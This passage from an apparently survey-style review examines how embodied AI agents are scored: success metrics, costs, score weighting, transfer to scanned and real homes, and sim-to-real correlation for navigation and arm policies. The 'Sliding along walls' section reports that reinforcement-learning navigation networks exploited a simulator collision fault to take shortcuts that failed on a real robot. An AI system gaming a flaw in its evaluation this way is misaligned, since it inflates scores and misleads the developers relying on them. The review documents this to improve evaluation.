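On the perception tasks, every agent's stable success is close to the cube of its mean. Sol's stable success is only 10%, even though it succeeded in almost half of its attempts, because its successes were spread over nine of the ten tasks. On the short tasks, stable success is mostly higher than the cube because the tasks differ more in difficulty. For example, Sol picked up a soup can every time but never managed to insert a tube into a rack.

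Users have good reason to prefer the stable score, since a robot that opens the drawer two times out of three is not much use. But the score discards information, because a task solved in two of three attempts counts the same as one never solved. The score can also fall but never rise as attempts are added, so results from three attempts and from five are not comparable.

Three successes are also weak evidence of reliability. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time will pass all three attempts about half the time. An agent would need 29 successes in 29 attempts at a task to show, with 95% confidence, that it succeeds at least 90% of the time. Each attempt also starts from the same state, so the score captures variation in the agent's behaviour but not in the scene.

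For long tasks, Diao and colleagues divide the smallest number of stages completed in any of the three attempts by the number of stages in the task. An agent that completes four, four and zero stages of a four-stage task scores zero, although its mean is 67%.

The choice of measure can change the conclusion of an experiment. When Opus 5 received a video of someone else's successful run, its stable stage completion fell from 8.3% to 5.8%, and Diao and colleagues see no clear benefit from the video. But its mean stage completion, calculated from their results for each task, rose from about 12% to 22%. The video seems to have helped Opus 5 get further on average without making it more consistent.

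### Cost, time and damage

Success rates don't show how much time or how many tokens an agent uses. In LIBERO-Agent, Astra averaged 11.5 minutes and 1.38 million tokens per episode, while Opus 5 averaged 22.0 minutes and 5.49 million tokens and succeeded less often. DeepSeek used the fewest tokens, 0.39 million, but had the lowest score. Average time partly depends on the success rate, because an agent that can't do a task may keep trying until the 30-minute limit.

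One agent can also use fewer tokens than another but take longer. In one of the arena's navigation tasks, Gemini 4 Argon and DeepSeek both reached a chair. Gemini used 158,000 tokens and took 437 seconds, while DeepSeek used 938,000 tokens and took 406 seconds. Which agent is preferable depends on whether token use or time matters more to the user.

Astra failed only a fifth of the arena's planning tasks, but those failures used 55.5% of its tokens. The eight sitting tasks, which no agent could do, used nearly two thirds of those tokens, partly because they allow up to two million tokens each, compared with 320,000 for an ALFRED task. An average per task would hide this concentration and suggest that household planning generally takes many tokens.

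Damage is harder to find in the results. One LIBERO-Agent task is to rearrange three bowls without any touching the table, and the program monitors contact throughout. Astra completed none of the stages in three attempts, but completed all of them in each of three attempts with a video to follow. Diao and colleagues examined failures in the five hardest long tasks. In 53% of the stages that Astra attempted and failed, an action at one stage had disturbed, blocked or undone another. The figure for Opus 5 and Fable was zero, mostly because they failed at the operation itself.

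These checks cover only objects that matter to the task. A household robot given three jobs a day would fail about 110 times a year at a success rate of 90%. Stopping to ask for help is a much less serious failure than dropping a plate, but neither study's success rate distinguishes the two.

### The case for one headline number

Despite these objections, an overall score has advantages over a long table of separate scores. EmbodiedBench has 22 subset scores, and a team that can choose among them will usually find one where its agent leads. A single score with a formula fixed in advance prevents this. It also has a smaller margin of error than any subset score, because it covers more tasks. Finally, a competition needs a rule for choosing a winner, which an overall score provides.

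LIBERO-Agent's overall score shows how much the weighting of tasks can affect a result. It gives 50 of 100 points to the five hardest long tasks, 20 to the other long tasks, 15 to the short tasks and 15 to perception. Astra succeeded in every attempt at the perception tasks and the easier short tasks, yet its overall score is 45.0, which sounds mediocre.

Sol scores 10.8 and Qwen 10.5. If ten points of weight moved from the easier long tasks to success on the perception tasks, Qwen would lead Sol 12.5 to 10.2. No choice of weights could reverse the order of the top three, because Astra does at least as well as Opus 5 on every component of the score, and Opus 5 does at least as well as Fable.

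Component scores are a useful check on any combined score. If one agent leads or ties on every component, the weights affect only the size of its lead. In the Embodied Agent Arena, Astra leads in planning and Opus 5.5 in manipulation, so a combined score would mainly reflect how much weight its designers gave each skill.

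## Whether scores carry over to other scenes and real homes

Nearly all the scores so far come from the simulated rooms of one benchmark. Someone who wants a household robot needs to know whether an agent would do as well in a different home and in a real one. Researchers have tested this by moving the tasks into scans of real homes and by running agents on robots.

### ALFRED's chores in scanned homes

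ALFRED's scenes are single rooms built from computer-drawn furniture. In *ReALFRED*, Kim, Min and colleagues (2024) set the same seven types of task in 150 scanned homes, where a single task can take the agent through several rooms. They scanned homes outside the United States using three colour cameras and a depth sensor, taking a scan every 2.5 m and extra scans for spots hidden by furniture.

In a raw scan, a mug is part of the same surface as the table under it. The team separated objects from the background by hand, replaced parts of them with movable 3D models, and added textures to show changes of state, such as a stain on a dirty plate. The benchmark runs in AI2-THOR and uses ALFRED's scoring rules. Its homes have about 28 m² of walkable floor each, compared with 11 m² in ALFRED.

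Kim and colleagues then trained seven existing systems on the new homes and tested them in 135 familiar homes and 15 unseen ones. The table sets their success rates, in percent, beside the ALFRED scores listed by Qian and colleagues. MOCA is a network like ABP, HLSM builds a map like FILM, and LLM-Planner adds a language model to a map. (The ALFRED scores are with step-by-step instructions, except HLSM's.)

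| System | Type | ALFRED, seen | ReALFRED, seen | ALFRED, unseen | ReALFRED, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First baseline | Network | 4.0 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| MOCA | Network | 26.8 | 14.1 | 7.7 | 0.6 |
| ABP | Network | 44.6 | 27.4 | 15.4 | 3.5 |
| HLSM | Map | 25.1 | 6.3 | 16.3 | 0.5 |
| FILM | Map | 27.7 | 8.8 | 26.5 | 2.2 |
| CAPEAM | Map | 51.8 | 15.6 | 46.1 | 2.9 |
| LLM-Planner | Map | – | 8.2 | – | 1.9 |
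| People | – | – | – | 91.0 | 85.0 |

CAPEAM lost 94% of its success rate in unseen scenes and ABP lost 77%. People's success rate fell by only six percentage points, so the tasks are still feasible. In familiar homes, ABP now clearly leads CAPEAM, which was ahead in ALFRED. The order is less certain in unseen homes, where ABP leads on the test set but CAPEAM (4.9%) and FILM (4.4%) are slightly ahead of it (4.2%) on the validation set. Kim and colleagues nevertheless describe ABP as the best system there.

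### Doorways, distance and appearance

The methods that build maps had trouble with doorways. Their cameras often missed a doorway in the corner of a room, so the map ended at the walls. FILM and CAPEAM also enlarge obstacles on the map to keep the robot from bumping into things, which does little harm in a single room but can close a narrow doorway on the map.

ABP had difficulty with doorways too, and its collisions in the two largest validation homes clustered around them. It completed 5.5% of the tasks in homes with up to about 30 m² of walkable floor and 1.8% in larger ones. Kim and colleagues also found that it visited every place the task required in 84.8% of ALFRED episodes and 59.2% of ReALFRED episodes, whether or not it then handled the objects correctly.

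Navigation explains only part of the drop. If ABP had handled objects as well as before, its success rate should have dropped from 15.4% to about 11% (15.4 × 59.2 / 84.8), but it dropped to about 4%. ReALFRED also has more kinds of objects and longer tasks, and its images look different.

To isolate the effect of appearance, the team trained one copy of ABP on ALFRED's drawn rooms and another on the scans, then tested both in unseen scanned homes on tasks with familiar objects. The first succeeded in one of 873 tasks (0.115%) and the second in 21 (2.405%), so training on the scans clearly helped.

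Kim and colleagues also tried a filter that makes scanned images look like ALFRED's. They report that success on single-room tasks rose from zero to 0.327%, but that is one success in 306 tasks, which is too little to show that the filter works.

### 83% in real homes and 24.9% in simulation

*GOAT* (Chang, Gervet and colleagues, 2023) reports on the real-home project that ran parallel to GOAT-Bench. Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, searched for 675 goals in nine rented homes without a pre-made map and reached 83% of them. Modular GOAT, the version of this system in GOAT-Bench, reaches 24.9% of the goals on the unseen split.

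It would be wrong to conclude that real homes are easier, because almost everything else differs as well.

| | Real homes | GOAT-Bench, unseen split |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes | 9 rented homes | 36 scanned homes |
| Object categories | 15 common ones, such as chair, sink and teddy bear | 36, from an open-ended vocabulary |
| Object detector | Mask R-CNN, trained on photographs | Detic, which accepts any category name |
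| Descriptions of goals | Written by people | Generated by language models |
| Robot | Spot, with its own walking controller | Simulated Stretch |
| Limit per goal | 200 robot steps | 500 actions |
| Success rate | 83.0% | 24.9% |
| SPL | 64.2% | 17.2% |

The detector matters a good deal. Chang and colleagues chose Mask R-CNN, from 2017, because newer open-vocabulary detectors, including Detic, were less reliable on common objects in their early tests. Khanna and colleagues needed a detector that was not limited to a fixed list of objects. Even with true labels, Modular GOAT reached only 54.3%, so recognition accounts for about half of the 58-point gap.

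The pair does show that a system can score low on GOAT-Bench and still perform well in real homes, if the user asks only for common objects. Some comparisons also give the same result in simulation and on the robot. CLIP on Wheels, which has no separate memory of each object, is behind in simulation and on the robot (50.7%). Erasing the map after each goal also lowers performance in both, and on the robot it reduced success to 60.3% and SPL to 18.8%.

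In real homes, the robot's success rate rose from 60% on the first goal to 90% from the fifth goal on. This improvement did not appear in simulation, where Khanna and colleagues found that Modular GOAT's SPL rose from 12.4% to 18.7% over the first three subtasks but its success rate did not improve. A developer who had only the simulated result would underestimate how much experience in a home can help this system.

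### Running the same routes in a room and its scan

A fair comparison needs the same agents and the same routes in simulation and in the real world. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) set up cardboard obstacles in a lab room of 6.5 by 10 m, scanned the room in three arrangements and loaded the scans into Habitat. They tested how well nine navigation networks reached given coordinates in the scans and on a small wheeled robot called LoCoBot. On the robot, each network attempted five routes per arrangement three times each, for a total of 405 runs over about 40 hours.

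To measure the match, they used the sim-to-real correlation coefficient (SRCC). If agent i scores sᵢ in simulation and rᵢ in reality, and s̄ and r̄ are the averages over all agents, then

SRCC = Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(rᵢ − r̄) / √( Σ (sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ (rᵢ − r̄)² ).

The SRCC is the ordinary Pearson correlation. A value near 1 means that agents with higher simulated scores also score higher on the robot, in roughly fixed proportion. The scores themselves can still differ. If three agents score 90%, 80% and 70% in simulation and 45%, 40% and 35% on the robot, the SRCC is exactly 1.

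With the settings of a 2019 Habitat competition, the correlation between success in simulation and on the robot (SRCC) was only 0.18. Nearly all the networks succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their results on the robot varied widely. For SPL, the correlation was 0.60, and simulation ranked nine of the 36 pairs of networks in the opposite order from the robot tests.

### Sliding along walls

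Part of the mismatch came from how the simulator, Habitat, handled collisions. When an agent walked into a wall at an angle, Habitat moved it along the wall instead of stopping it. Networks trained by reinforcement learning had learned to use this to take shortcuts, which failed on the real robot because it stopped when it touched a wall. Habitat also measured each step as a straight line from start to finish, even if that line went through an obstacle, so a path could be measured as shorter than the shortest possible one.

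Kadian and colleagues tried different combinations of sliding and simulated motor noise. The best combination, with neither sliding nor noise, raised the SRCC to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for SPL, and reduced the number of wrongly ordered pairs from nine to five. They chose the settings using the same nine networks on which they reported the result, so the correlation for new agents might well be lower.

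The sliding setting still matters for GOAT-Bench, which runs in Habitat. *End-to-End Navigation with Vision Language Models* (2024) reports switching sliding off before comparing its agent with the first GOAT-Bench systems. Papers that don't report this setting omit a factor that can affect both success and SPL.

An agent can also depend on a simulator's details without exploiting a fault. ESCAPE, the best ALFRED system, divides a room into 25 cm squares, the same length as one step in ALFRED. When Qian and colleagues made the squares slightly larger or smaller, success in unseen validation rooms fell from 61% to 52–53%. They attribute the drop to the squares no longer matching the step length. A robot whose wheels slip would not stay aligned with the squares.

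### Maps and networks in six real homes

*Navigating to Objects in the Real World* (Gervet, Chintala and colleagues, 2022) compared three kinds of agent on a Stretch robot, with ten episodes in each of six homes. The robot had to find one of six kinds of object, such as a couch or a toilet, and stop within 1 m of it. The classical agent builds a map and always explores the nearest unknown area. The modular agent builds the same map but has learned where to look for each object. The end-to-end agent is a single network that turns images into movements.

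The classical agent scored 78% in simulation and 80% in the real homes, the modular one 81% and 90%, and the end-to-end one 77% and 23%. The end-to-end network worked directly from camera images, which differ between scans and real rooms, while a map of objects looks much the same in both.

The fall from 77% to 23% is partly the result of comparing two versions of the network. Before the main trials, the team tested four versions in one home, with ten episodes each:

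| Version of the network | Success on simulated benchmark | Success in one real home |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator's camera settings and an object recogniser trained in simulation | 77% | 0% |
| Robot's camera settings | 71% | 0% |
| Robot's camera settings and a recogniser trained on real images | 61% | 10% |
| The same, trained only by imitation | 48% | 30% |

The version that scored 77% in simulation never succeeded on the robot. Gervet and colleagues used the last version in all six homes, so its own success rate fell from 48% to 23%. The network still transferred far worse than the maps did. The table is also a warning about tuning, since the changes that raised the simulated score made the robot's score worse or left it at zero. (With ten episodes each, the exact order on the robot is uncertain.)

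Even the modular agent failed for different reasons in the two settings. Five of its six failures in real homes came from depth sensor errors, which mirrors and television screens can cause. The simulated benchmark assumed perfect depth readings, and the agent failed in 18.6% of its episodes. More than half of those failures came from misidentified objects, often where the scan was poor. A team choosing what to fix from the simulated failures would have worked on object recognition, which caused no failures in the real homes.

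### Robot arms in 2025 and 2026

Recent comparisons of this kind mostly test robot-arm policies, trained programs that turn camera images into arm movements. They cover tabletop work rather than whole household tasks, but they test the same assumption, that the agent that does better in simulation also does better on a robot.

*RobotArena ∞* (2025) makes the simplest check by recreating one task, putting a carrot on a plate. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) compares its simulated scores with existing records of real trials, including 752 of picking things up. *WorldComposer* (2026), *DREAM* (2026) and *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026) test policies in digital versions of real scenes, though *YUBI-Real2Sim* only checks which of two policies is better. *SO-101 Bench* (2026) compares a language-model agent that controls the arm through code with four trained policies on 45 matched layouts. *When the Simulator Fails,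 Not the Policy* (2026) tests five models in RoboTwin before and after repairing faults in how its physics engine handles contact.

| Study | Policies | Did simulation preserve the order? | Simulated success compared with real |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RobotArena ∞* | 3 | Yes, two succeeded and one failed in both | – |
| *MolmoSpaces*, picking up | Several | Almost entirely (rank correlation 0.98) | – |
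| *WorldComposer* | 4 | Yes | Close |
| *DREAM* | 3 | Yes, on both tasks | Mostly 7 to 14 points lower |
| *YUBI-Real2Sim* | 2 | In 8 of 9 comparisons | – |
| *SO-101 Bench* | 5 | Yes | Higher for every policy |
| *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* | 5 | Not as released (0.40); almost entirely after repair (0.97) | Higher for every model |

Simulation usually identified the better policy, but its estimates of how often that policy would succeed were poor, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Several of these studies also had few policies to rank. A random order is right one time in six with three policies and one time in 120 with five, so the match in *SO-101 Bench* is better evidence than the one in *DREAM*.

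The improvement reported in the RoboTwin study depends heavily on its measure, rank correlation. The simulator as released ranked a model called HyVLA first, with 90 successes in 100, but on the robot HyVLA came fourth, with 20 in 30. The top four models scored 24, 23, 21 and 20 on the robot, so their true order is uncertain. If HyVLA had succeeded twice more on the robot, the rank correlation would have risen from 0.70 before the simulator's repair to 0.87 after it, instead of from 0.40 to 0.97. The models tested on the robot also had extra training on real demonstrations, and the three robot tasks were not the same as the five in simulation.

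A rank correlation treats every swap alike, whether the two policies are nearly equal or far apart. As *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) explains, another measure, mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), takes the size of the real difference into account. For each policy, it finds the worst mistake that simulation makes in ordering it against another one:

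MMRV = (1/n) × Σᵢ maxⱼ |rᵢ − rⱼ|,

where j runs over the policies that simulation puts on the wrong side of policy i, and the term is zero if there are none. For RoboTwin as released, the five terms are 0.13, 0.13, 0.10, 0.03 and 0, which gives an MMRV of 0.08. A team that trusted the simulator and chose HyVLA would have lost 13 percentage points of real success compared with the best model. That is a real cost, but less alarming than a correlation of 0.40 suggests.

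RoboTwin also supplied the 50 tasks on which Opus 5.5 ranked ahead of Gemini 4 Argon in the Embodied Agent Arena's manipulation results. If those runs used the engine with the contact faults, the faults may have affected that ranking too.

### What "pick up" and "open" leave out

The policies in these arm studies have to close a gripper around a real object. In ALFRED, EB-ALFRED and ReALFRED, the agent issues a command and the simulator changes the object's state, so the agent never has to carry out the grasp. ReALFRED's homes look more realistic, but its agents use the same commands.

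| Command | Change in the simulator | What a robot would also have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up the mug | The mug is in the robot's hand | Choose where to grip, avoid the glass beside it, and hold on without slipping |
| Open the fridge | Closed becomes open | Find the handle, pull harder if the door sticks, and move out of its way |
| Slice the tomato | The tomato becomes slices | Hold it still and control the knife |
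| Wash the mug | Dirty becomes clean | Reach the inside and empty out the water before carrying it |
| Put down the plate | The plate is on the table | Find a flat, clear space and let go gently |

ALFRED's pixel masks come closest to the problem a real robot faces. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* traces them to robotics research in which a robot uses an object's outline to plan its grasp, though ALFRED leaves out the grasp.

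*Embodied Concept Learner* (2023), which presents an ALFRED system, defends this division. It treats controlling the robot's body and following instructions as separate problems, so a team could solve each and combine the results. Robots already work this way to some extent. In 30 further trials, Chang and colleagues asked Spot to fetch objects, and Spot used the manufacturer's skills to pick them up and put them down. It found 79% of the objects and 87% of the destinations. These figures cover only the search, not how often Spot delivered the object.

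The two problems are also harder to separate when something goes wrong. The tomato task in EB-ALFRED includes 13 commands for the robot's hand. If each worked 95% of the time and the robot never recovered from a failure, about half the runs would fail for that reason alone. Recovery depends partly on planning, as it does with failed trips. Some failures also change the task. An agent can retry a missed grasp, but if it breaks a mug, it has to find another and deal with the pieces.

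The evidence that simulation predicts real performance is also weaker for doors than for grasping. *MolmoSpaces* reports a positive correlation for opening and closing things, but with wider margins of error because there were fewer real trials. A team with a robot could measure how often its gripper succeeds in opening a fridge or lifting a mug, and make EB-ALFRED's commands fail at the same rates. The score would still leave out spills and breakages, but it would show how well the agent's plans work when its gripper is unreliable.
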